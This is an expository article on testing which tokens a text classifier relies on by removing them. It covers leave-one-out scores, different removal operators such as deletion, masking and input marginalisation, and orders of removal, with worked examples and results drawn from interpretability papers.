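# Testing a text classifier's reliance on particular tokens by removing them

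## Text classifiers and the idea of removing words

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and the systems that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks whose output depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a particular review was classified as negative. One way to learn something about the reason, which takes little computation, is to remove a word from the text, run the classifier again and record how much its output changes. Repeating this with more and more words removed produces a curve, and researchers use such curves to judge which words a classifier depends on.

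Their experiments keep returning to a handful of tasks:

- Film-review sentiment, positive or negative. The SST-2 collection holds single sentences and phrases from reviews, IMDb whole reviews.
- Inference between two sentences. The classifier labels a second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. SNLI is the usual collection, and e-SNLI adds explanations that crowd workers wrote.
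- News topics. AG News sorts short news items into world, sport, business, and science and technology.
- Toxic comments, meaning online posts that human raters have marked as abusive or acceptable.

### From a sentence to a probability

A classifier given the invented review "a dull plot but superb acting" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a transformer, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so common words stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. It also puts a classification token at the front of every text and a separator token between two sentences it has to compare.

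The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding (768 numbers in the smaller BERT). It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and BERT adds a third to show which of two sentences the token belongs to.

Attention mixes these vectors. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) describes how the model computes three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights, and builds the token's new vector from the weighted values. The smaller BERT does this in 12 successive layers. By the end, the vector for "acting" also depends on "superb" and "dull", so removing a word changes the vectors of all its neighbours.

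For the final step BERT uses only the vector of the classification token. A last layer of weights converts it into one score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the review gets a logit of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The exponentials are about 9.03 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The classifier predicts "positive" with confidence 0.90. Confidence here always means the probability of the class predicted for the original text. Even if removing words changes the prediction to "negative", confidence still means the probability of "positive".

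The recipe is still in use. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) applied it to ModernBERT, a newer model whose large version has 395 million weights, and used five sentiment classes instead of two. ModernBERT was attractive because it costs less to train and run than models with billions of weights.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT and its close relative RoBERTa are encoders, so each token's vector can depend on the tokens to its left and right. Both models learn by filling in missing tokens. In BERT's first stage of training, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of "this movie is great" with a mask token in place of "great".

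An encoder therefore already has a token that marks a missing word, which is convenient for anyone who wants to remove words. But as Devlin and colleagues pointed out, the mask does not occur in fine-tuning, the second stage of training, in which the model learns the classification task. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier has processed many masks, but typically none while it was learning to classify sentiment.

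Decoder-only language models, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. To use one as a classifier, people usually wrap the text in an instruction and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. These models have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that they never learned to treat the usual substitutes, an embedding of zeros or a padding token, as an absence of information. Because these models process text from left to right, removing a word from the middle of a text changes only the vectors that come after it.

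Even so, removal tests on decoders are now common. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) ran them on SST-2 and IMDb with Llama and Mistral. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used five decoder-only models on eight datasets and ranked the instruction's tokens along with the text's.

In that work, Llama-2, a model from 2023, labelled 49.4% of the SST-2 sentences correctly when prompted without examples, which is about chance on a two-class task. A fine-tuned BERT classifier had reached 92.66% on SST-2 in *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021). A model at chance level still produces a confidence for every sentence, and removing words still changes that confidence, so the test can describe how a classifier behaves whether or not the classifier is accurate.

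### The leave-one-out score

The question behind the method is a counterfactual: what would the prediction have been without this word? The simplest answer is the leave-one-out score. Write x for the text, f(x) for the classifier's confidence, and x₋ᵢ for the text without token i. Then

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance in this way, with the sign chosen so that a fall in confidence gives a positive number. Whether to delete the token, mask it or replace it with something neutral is a separate choice. The example below deletes the token and uses invented numbers.

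| Token removed | Confidence in "positive" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | – |
| a | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| plot | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| but | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| superb | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| acting | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The prediction depends heavily on "superb". Without it, confidence falls to 0.22 and the predicted class changes to "negative". "Dull" has a negative score because removing it raises the confidence. Removing "but" lowers the confidence by 0.12, even though the word has no sentiment of its own. Perhaps the classifier uses it to determine which half of the sentence to weight. The six scores add up to 0.76. The definition doesn't require them to add up to 0.90, or to any other total, because each score compares the full sentence with a sentence that lacks one word, and the words affect the prediction in combination.

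The softmax also makes the drop in confidence depend on how confident the classifier was to begin with. Suppose that removing a word narrows the gap between the two logits by 2. If the gap was 2.2, confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.55, but if it was 6, confidence drops only from 0.998 to 0.982. A small score on a very confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that the word did not matter. Pham and colleagues computed their leave-one-out scores on log-odds, which for two classes directly track the gap between the logits.

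Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n runs of the model in addition to the original one. This is quick for SST-2, where the average example has about 20 tokens, but slow for long documents. Feng and colleagues instead used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each embedding and gives approximate scores for all the words in a single forward and backward pass. In their experiments, this method picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive search.

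### Where the idea came from

The principle is older than neural text classifiers. Pham and colleagues list Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko among its sources. Their 2008 method scores a feature in any kind of data by comparing a model's prediction with its average prediction when that feature's value varies.

Martens and Provost (2011) studied how to explain the labels that classifiers give documents in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. In the journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a document's class. One web page was no longer classified as adult content after six words were removed, including "welcome". They attributed the role of this word, which seemed odd at first, to the way adult sites greet visitors, with a line of welcome and a request to confirm their age.

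Three papers of 2016 brought the idea to neural networks for language:

- Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, left out one word of an image caption at a time and measured how far the network's vector for the whole sentence moved. Without "pizza", a caption that had retrieved a picture of a pizza retrieved a table of salad-like dishes.
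- *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) deleted words in sequence, ordered by their estimated relevance, and set the result against random deletion averaged over ten runs. This is already the modern test in outline.
- Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and gave the approach the name "erasure".

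In the third of these papers, Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label, whereas the leave-one-out score above uses the *predicted* one. This suited their aim, which was partly to find out why models fail. They compared three recurrent networks, a type that transformers have since largely replaced. The most accurate network was also the most sensitive to sentiment words: "wonderful" had an average score of 9.5 in that network and 0.7 in the simplest one. The negative scores, which marked words whose removal helped the network, were more instructive. In the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", the network did better without "skip", which had misled it because the word usually signals a bad film.

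Later work on transformers suggests that predictions depend less on single words than earlier results implied. Pham and colleagues found in 2021 that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers only marginally. Accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, so a deletion can still shift confidence considerably. Even so, the finding is a reason to remove several words and track the full decline.

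Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods work by removing features, and differ only in how they remove them, which output they examine, and how they summarise the effect. They also connected the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one respect and have different outcomes, that difference is a cause or part of one. Text fits this method imperfectly because deleting a word can change other things too. Deleting "superb" from the review above also moves the word after it up one place, and in other sentences a deletion can break the grammar.

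### What people use it for

Removal tests are appealing largely because they need only the classifier's outputs. Computing gradients requires access to the weights, which companies that sell predictions online rarely give. An outside auditor can still send the text with and without a word and compare the two probabilities. If the service returns only a label, the auditor can detect only the removals that change it.

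Developers use removal to find spurious cues, which are words that correlate with a class in the training data but have no real bearing on it. Removal alone doesn't show whether a cue is spurious. For example, removing "welcome" showed that the word mattered to the adult-content classifier, but recognizing it as a sensible cue required some knowledge of websites.

Removing words can also check other explanations. Attribution methods score each token's importance, and many produce highlighted text that looks convincing whether or not the scores are right. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for a Python library, recommends deleting the highlighted words to see whether the output changes. In its example, after words such as "kidney", "pain" and "medication" are deleted from a post about kidney stones, the classifier rates a newsgroup on Christianity (0.41) above the medical one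 (0.38).

Masking the tokens with the highest attributions sometimes barely changes a model's prediction. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. In the most accurate model, the tokens with the highest attributions included "reach" and "cookies", which describe the picture. Masking the top 5% of tokens lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than 0.01 on average, and masking the top 50% raised it by about 0.03. The attributions were therefore a poor guide to what that model relied on.

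Plain leave-one-out is also still used. *AISA* (2026) classifies reports of workplace accidents by event, source, nature of injury and part of body. It removes each word in turn, scores the report again, and highlights the words whose removal lowers the probability most, to show readers what each code was based on.

*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used word removal to test a hypothesis about three classifiers that decide jointly. In 98 posts where one classifier was wrong but the joint decision was right, it removed the five words that best separated the two correct classifiers from the mistaken one. The baseline was removing five random words, drawn three times. Removing the chosen words changed the joint decision in 57 posts, and in 52 of those the new decision matched the mistaken classifier's original answer.

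The idea has since spread beyond classification. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one word from a prompt and measures the change in the average log-probability of the response the model wrote to the full prompt. Its score ignores the sign of the change, so a word counts the same whether removing it makes the response more or less probable. By this score, "dull" would rank ahead of "acting" in the review above.

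## Ways of taking a token out

The leave-one-out scores for "a dull plot but superb acting" came from deleting one word at a time. Deletion is the simplest removal operator, or rule for taking a token out, but there are at least half a dozen others, and they can produce different scores for the same word. Some replace the token with something else, and others change the model's calculations instead of the text.

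The table shows the review without "superb" under each of them. The box stands for a special token.

| Operator | What the classifier processes |
|---|---|
| none | a dull plot but superb acting |
| deletion | a dull plot but acting |
| mask, unknown or padding token | a dull plot but ▢ acting |
| zero embedding | the full review, with zeros as the embedding of "superb" |
| attention mask | the full review, with "superb" hidden from the other tokens |
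| input marginalisation | a dull plot but good acting, a dull plot but bad acting, and so on, averaged |
| infill from other texts | a dull plot but camera acting |

### What happens inside the transformer

Deleting a word shortens the sequence, so every later word gets a different position vector. This hardly matters when only one word is deleted, but deleting most of a long review puts words that were sentences apart next to each other.

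Replacing "superb" with a mask token keeps every other token in its position. The model looks up the mask's embedding instead of the word's, and the other tokens attend to it as they would to any word. BERT learned to fill in masked words, so it may partly reconstruct a word that is easy to guess from the context.

Some researchers replace the token with the unknown token, which normally stands for text outside the model's vocabulary. Others use the padding token, which normally fills short texts up to a common length so that a computer can process several at once. The model usually ignores padding, but when a padding token replaces a word in mid-sentence, the other tokens attend to it, which would rarely if ever happen in training.

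A stand-in can lower the confidence all by itself. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with confidence 0.979. A padding token in place of the second comma brought this down to 0.890. With the word "a" there instead, confidence was 0.977. The comma presumably had little to do with the prediction, and most of the fall came from the padding token. (Kim and colleagues call this operator "zero" erasure because the padding token is number 0 in BERT's vocabulary. It is not the same thing as a zero embedding.)

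Replacing a token's embedding with a vector of zeros doesn't remove the token completely. If the zeros go in at the input, BERT still adds the position vector to them. The other tokens also still attend to that position to some degree, because the softmax that produces attention weights never yields a weight of exactly zero.

Hiding a token with the attention mask comes closer to really removing it. The mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each token, that transformers use to hide padding. Setting the entry for "superb" to 0 prevents every other token from attending to it in any layer. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) introduced this as a removal operator in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. According to the paper's *Supplement*, they multiply the attention weights by the mask and rescale the remaining weights to add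 up to 1. Suppose 0.4 of the attention from "acting" goes to "superb" and 0.3 goes to "plot". With "superb" hidden, the share for "plot" rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The same rescaling happens under deletion, and the only difference is that masking keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. Unlike deletion, masking requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can't use it.

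### Averaging over suggested words

Kim and colleagues were worried about more than commas. Neural networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data, so an operator that produces odd sentences will exaggerate the importance of words that hardly matter. Their alternative, input marginalisation, compares the original sentence with versions that have some other plausible word in the gap. BERT suggests the words and supplies a likelihood for each. The confidence "without" token i is then the weighted average

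f̄(x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · f(x with w in place i)

where w runs over BERT's vocabulary, p(w | x₋ᵢ) is the likelihood BERT gives to w in that place, and f is the classifier's confidence. Here is the calculation for "superb", with invented numbers and only four candidates:

| Word in the gap | BERT's likelihood | Confidence in "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
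| superb | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The average is 0.61, so confidence falls by 0.29, compared with 0.68 under deletion. Both figures are correct, because deletion compares "superb" with nothing, whereas marginalisation compares it with the words that could have stood there, and "good" would have supported the prediction almost as strongly. The difference can be useful. In a review containing "bit" and "disappointing", Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the prediction "negative", since a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Using the padding token did not reveal this.

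The full sum takes a lot of computation, because every token in BERT's vocabulary requires its own run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore dropped candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescaled the rest. Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely, which covered between 81% and 92% of the probability on their three datasets. Removing several tokens at once takes even more computation, because the classifier has to run on every combination of candidates. Ten candidates for each of five gaps make 100,000 sentences.

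Kim and colleagues express the score as a difference in log-odds instead of probability. On SST-2, whose annotators also rated individual words, neutral words scored an average of 0.053 under marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. This gap would be expected if the padding token inflated the scores of unimportant words, but also if marginalisation made scores too small in general, which turned out to be a real problem.

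### A comparison of five operators

Hase and colleagues measured how much each operator reduces a classifier's accuracy. They compared deletion, the mask token, the zero embedding, the attention mask and input marginalisation, using BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SNLI and SST-2. For each combination they trained ten models from different random starting points. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each text and recorded the fall in accuracy. Some fall is inevitable because the text contains less information, but the choice of tokens did not depend on the operator, so they took any difference between operators as a sign of how strange the resulting inputs were to the model.

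The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the next operator by up to 1.6 points of accuracy for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Input marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

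Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or the mask token for classifiers with ordinary training. When they trained classifiers on texts with tokens missing, the differences between operators almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues had rejected the mask token because it is absent from fine-tuning, but this was a mistake for at least these two encoders.

The poor performance of input marginalisation is surprising, because it is designed to produce natural sentences. The setup probably explains part of it. According to the *Supplement*, the other four operators used ten random sets of tokens for each text, and the majority of the ten predictions counted as the model's answer. Marginalisation used only one set because it was over ten times slower. When 80% of the tokens are removed, any given token has an 89% chance of surviving in at least one of ten versions, but only a 20%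 chance of surviving in a single version. Another possible reason is that when BERT fills in most of a review, it generates a largely new one, which may express a different opinion of the film.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unusual the altered text is for the classifier. Unlike deletion, the two operators that scored best keep the remaining words in their original positions, so some of their advantage may come from leaving the classifier more information.

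It is unsafe to apply the recommendation to decoder-only models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on SST-2 and one that follows instructions but has had no training on that dataset. They took out between 10% and 50% of the tokens and flagged a text as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For the fine-tuned version they flagged at most 2.3% of the altered texts, whichever operator they used. The instruction-following version was another matter. The ranges cover three attribution methods that chose which tokens to take out:

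| Operator | Altered texts flagged (instruction-following Gemma-2b) |
|---|---|
| unknown token | 97–100% |
| mask token | 93–99% |
| attention mask | 63–81% |
| deletion | 20–81% |

The mask token works well with BERT but is close to the worst choice here. This measure is harsh on the mask token, because a model almost always assigns low probability to a symbol it has rarely processed, and it can still classify an improbable text sensibly. But the result suggests that advice from 2021 about encoders is a poor guide to classifiers built from a general-purpose language model and a prompt.

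### Why "hot" scores zero

Pham and colleagues found a more basic problem with input marginalisation. One of the words BERT suggests for the gap is usually the original word, and putting it back changes nothing. Only the other candidates contribute to the score:

f(x) − f̄(x₋ᵢ) = Σ_{w ≠ xᵢ} p(w | x₋ᵢ) · [f(x) − f(x with w in place i)]

Each difference in the square brackets is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 − p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ), the total probability of words other than the original. This limit doesn't depend on the classifier.

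Pham and colleagues give an example from e-SNLI. The premise is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and the second sentence has the people preparing cars for racing. The classifier correctly predicts a contradiction, and "hot air balloons" is the part of the premise that the cars contradict. But when "hot" is removed, BERT gives it a likelihood of 0.9997, so the measured fall in confidence can be at most 0.0003. The likelihoods of "air" (0.988) and "balloons" (0.963) are nearly as high, so their scores must also be small. Pham and colleagues then replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the scores of all three words stayed close to zero each time.

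The test is supposed to show what the classifier relies on. It is true that "hot" adds nothing to "air balloons", but that is a fact about English, so it doesn't justify the result.

Predictable words are common. BERT's top suggestion was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with much longer texts. BERT gave those words an average likelihood of between 0.81 and 0.86, from which Pham and colleagues derive a typical ceiling of about 0.19. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the ceiling applies to probabilities and the scores are in log-odds (to base 2), where a fall from 0.999 to 0.81 is a fall from about 10 to about 2. A word with a likelihood of 0.81 can therefore still get a high score, although a word like "hot" can't.

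Excluding the original word, "hot", from the average would leave only sentences to which BERT assigns very low likelihoods, and BERT was used to avoid such sentences. The next candidate, "compressed", has a likelihood of 0.0001.

Pham and colleagues also explain why the method had looked so good. Kim and colleagues had tested it by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with words from BERT and measuring how fast confidence fell, so they used BERT both to compute the scores and to check them. Pham and colleagues ran both that test and one that deletes the tokens on SST-2. The results are areas under the confidence curve, and lower is better.

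| Scores computed by | Test by BERT replacement | Test by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| input marginalisation | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| padding token | 0.497 | 0.437 |
| unknown token | 0.505 | 0.446 |
| deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 |

The ranking reverses almost completely. Each operator's scores do best on the test that uses the same operator, so neither test shows which scores are better. Other comparisons, such as agreement with the words that people had highlighted, gave no evidence that marginalisation improves on plain deletion.

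Pham and colleagues did find BERT's suggestions useful when many words are removed at once. LIME, an attribution method, removes random sets of words, about half of each text on average, and estimates each word's importance from the results. The researchers changed LIME to fill the gaps with BERT's top suggestions. They then deleted the 30% of words that each version ranked highest and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was 77.5% with the original LIME and 70.8% with the BERT version, so the BERT version had picked out more of the words that carry the sentiment. This makes sense because removing one word does little damage for a more natural sentence to repair. It lowered the SST classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points with deletion and 2.2 with replacement, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16.4.

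### Filling in words from other texts

BERT's suggestions often restore the missing word because they fit the context. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses replacements that ignore the context. Its operator, retrieval infill, draws tokens from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out tokens that point to a particular class. The text keeps its length but usually makes no sense. The filter is also imperfect. It had no topic words for AG News, and 3.7% of the 490 filled-in texts checked contained leftover class words.

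They compared infill with deletion on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights and four tasks (SST-2, IMDb, e-SNLI and AG News). An attribution method ranked the tokens of each text. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20%, took out all the others with one operator or the other, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They report the share of random token sets of the same size that the top-ranked tokens beat, so 50% means that the ranking was no better than chance. These are some of the results for rankings by attention weight:

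| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1, IMDb | 52.5% | 75.3% |

With deletion, attention appears to be an excellent guide to what Llama-3.2 uses on e-SNLI, but with infill it appears to be worse than picking tokens at random. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that infill may leave competing signals in the text. That seems plausible in an inference task, since a random word in one sentence can create a new conflict with the other.

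The direction reverses on IMDb, where infill gave the higher figure for four of the seven models. The paper argues that deleting four-fifths of a long review badly damages the text, while infill at least preserves its length, but it does not test this explanation separately.

Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55% as positive evidence for a ranking. Switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that line, four downwards and one (Llama-3.1 on IMDb) upwards. On the three datasets of short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points in favour of deletion. The mean gap was 4.6 points, but it drops to 2.7 without the Llama-3.2 result on e-SNLI. The choice of operator therefore usually makes little difference but occasionally overturns the conclusion, and nobody can tell in advance when it will. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend using at least two operators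 and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the result.

However, not every operator is suitable as a second one. In a small test with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences, the figure was 59.8% under deletion but about 13% when tokens were replaced with unknown or padding tokens. Basu and Chakraborty regard the model's outputs under those two replacement operators as degenerate and left them out of the main comparison.

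### Removing part of a token

The operators so far either remove a token or keep it, but attribution methods produce graded scores. Suppose two methods both rank "superb" and "but" highest in the review, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other with 0.6 and 0.5. A test that removes the top two words gives both methods the same result.

Soft removal takes the scores themselves into account. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set a random selection of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. To test what happens when important tokens go, they zero each number with a probability equal to the token's score:

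x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − sᵢ and 0 otherwise

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, sᵢ is its score between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the smaller BERT, a token with a score of 0.7 loses about 538 of its 768 numbers. To test whether the important tokens are enough by themselves, Zhao and Aletras swap the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens keep most of their numbers. In both cases, they compare the fall in confidence with the fall for an all-zero input.

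Soft and ordinary removal were judged by how often each rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores. When important tokens were removed, soft removal did this in 52.9% of cases and ordinary removal in 39.4%. When important tokens were kept, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Soft removal is clearly better than ordinary removal, but random guessing would get 50%.

Zhao and Aletras introduced the soft-removal measures in 2023. Zhao and Shan then used soft removal on text-generating models in *ReAGent* (2024), which attributes the measures to Zhao and Aletras. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* incorrectly credits Zhao and Shan with the idea.

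The removal operator has also changed. In the 2026 paper's version, a single random draw determines whether a token's whole embedding is kept or set to zero. When the test removes important tokens, a token with a score of 0.7 is zeroed in 70% of draws and left intact in the rest, so the removal is gradual only when averaged over many draws.

That paper, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also identifies a bias toward methods that assign high scores. If each score is the probability of keeping a token, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. A method with higher scores therefore keeps more of the text, which preserves more of the prediction whether or not the scores are any good. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. As expected,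 the random scores beat all six established attribution methods in the test of whether high-scoring words are enough to preserve the prediction.

The proposed correction, π-Soft, raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Take a text of four tokens. One method gives them scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and would keep 1.2 tokens on average, while another gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and would keep 3. For a target of π = 0.5, the first set of scores needs an α of about 0.46 and becomes 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. The second needs about 2.56 and becomes 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27. Both now keep two tokens on average, and the order of the tokens within each method is the same as before. The full procedure repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averages 15 random draws at each, and reports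 the area under the resulting curve.

With the correction, random scores dropped to last place on IMDb for both Llama and Mistral in the test that keeps high-scoring words. But in the test that removes them, random scores on SST-2 ranked first of nine methods for one model and second for the other. Either the attribution methods are poor on these short sentences or the test still fails to identify a good one, and the experiment doesn't show which.

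## The order in which tokens are removed

A test that removes several tokens in succession needs an order, because the classifier's confidence at each step depends on which tokens are already gone. No order is needed if each run removes a single token from the full text. For example, after two removals, "a dull plot but superb acting" could be missing "superb" and "but", which the prediction mostly depends on, or "dull" and "plot", which matter less.

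### Five removal orders

The table applies five orders to this review. The last two use its leave-one-out scores.

| Order | Sequence for the review | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| by position | a, dull, plot, but, superb, acting | whether the prediction depends on one part of the text |
| by word class (here nouns) | plot, acting, then the rest | whether it depends on one kind of word |
| random | for example plot, but, a, acting, dull, superb | how fast confidence falls when nobody has ranked the tokens |
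| most important first | superb, but, acting, a, plot, dull | whether the prediction needs the top-ranked tokens |
| least important first | dull, plot, a, acting, but, superb | whether it can do without the bottom-ranked tokens |

Removal orders based on position or word class depend only on the text. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) dropped nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word and reported the share of a model's original score that remained. For BERT on SST-2, the share was 0.92 without nouns, 0.95 without verbs, 0.98 without the first word and 1.00 without the last. A sentence often has several nouns but only one last word, so part of the difference may come from the number of words removed. Dropping the same number of random words would have shown how large that part is, but the paper's eight alterations don't include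 this test. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, only 0.05 of BERT's score remained without verbs. Removing the verb usually does make a sentence ungrammatical, so a classifier that changes its answer is often right.

Removing enough of the text tends to lower a classifier's confidence, whatever the order. A random order shows how large a fall to expect, and only the difference between that fall and the one under the ranked order is evidence about the ranking. *TabSHAP* (2026), for example, tests a language model that classifies records written out as text. It deletes one entry at a time, following *TabSHAP*'s own ranking, a ranking taken from a tree-based classifier, or a random permutation.

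Some researchers, including Han, Lee and Lee (2025) in *Contrast-CAT*, run the test in both directions. If the ranking is good, the classifier's confidence should fall early when the most important tokens are removed first, and only near the end when the least important are removed first.

"Least important" is ambiguous when scores can be negative. In the table, "dull" (−0.07) is removed first, and confidence rises to 0.97 before it falls. If the ranking ignores the sign, "dull" is the third most important token and "a" is removed first instead. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that papers often omit which convention they use, so readers have to check the code.

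### Fixed and recomputed rankings

The simplest procedure ranks the tokens once, on the full text, and removes them in that order. This works badly when words are redundant. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one of the three adjectives leaves two others to support the prediction, so all three get low leave-one-out scores.

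The alternative is to rank the remaining tokens again after every removal. A greedy order always takes the token whose removal lowers confidence most at that point. With invented numbers, the two procedures might compare like this:

| Tokens removed | Fixed ranking | Confidence | Recomputed ranking | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | great | 0.95 | great | 0.95 |
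| 2 | movie | 0.92 | superb | 0.85 |
| 3 | superb | 0.81 | beautiful | 0.35 |
| 4 | beautiful | 0.33 | movie | 0.33 |

On the full text, "movie" scored slightly higher than "superb", so the fixed ranking removes it second. After "great" is removed, "superb" matters more than "movie", but only the recomputed ranking reflects this. Both procedures end at the same confidence because they remove the same four words, but after three removals confidence has fallen by 0.18 with the fixed ranking and by 0.64 with the recomputed one.

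Recomputing the ranking after each removal takes more runs of the model. For a text of 20 tokens, a single leave-one-out ranking takes 20 runs, plus the original run on the full text. A greedy order takes 20 runs for the first removal, 19 for the second and so on, 210 in total.

| Procedure | Runs for 20 tokens | Runs for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out, ranked once | 20 | 300 |
| recomputed after each tenth of the text | 110 | 1,650 |
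| recomputed after each token | 210 | 45,150 |

Greedy removal can still miss the best order, because removing a token that has little effect by itself may increase the effect of later removals. For a 20-token sentence, an exhaustive search would have to compare 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. It would need far fewer classifier runs, since confidence depends only on which tokens are missing, but there would still be 2²⁰ versions of the sentence to test, just over a million.

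Zhou and Shah's results for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words show how much recomputing helps. They averaged the fall in confidence over all steps from the full sentence to an empty one. The average fall was 0.218 for a random order, 0.509 for a fixed leave-one-out ranking and 0.717 for a greedy search. Their search also favoured words that preserved the prediction on their own, so it isn't exactly the greedy order described above, but the gap between it and the fixed ranking is large.

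A compromise is to recompute the ranking less often. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the top-ranked tokens in stages, retraining the model and ranking the remaining tokens again at each stage. Across eight datasets, whether a ranking method beat random masking depended on both the model and the task. In the 2023 paper, Madsen and colleagues masked a fixed share of the tokens at each step, for instance 10%, and ranked the rest again without retraining the model. The models they used had learned to handle masks during fine-tuning.

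Greedy removal can also start with the least important tokens. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied it this way to the worked solutions that language models write for mathematics problems. At each step they deleted the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining solution and the answer. Symbols and equations remained longest, while pronouns and other references were removed early. Smaller models trained on the shortened solutions did better than those trained on solutions cut to the same length using other rankings, including one based on attention. Those other rankings were fixed, but they also measured different things from the greedy one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of recomputing the ranking after each removal.

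### Where rankings come from

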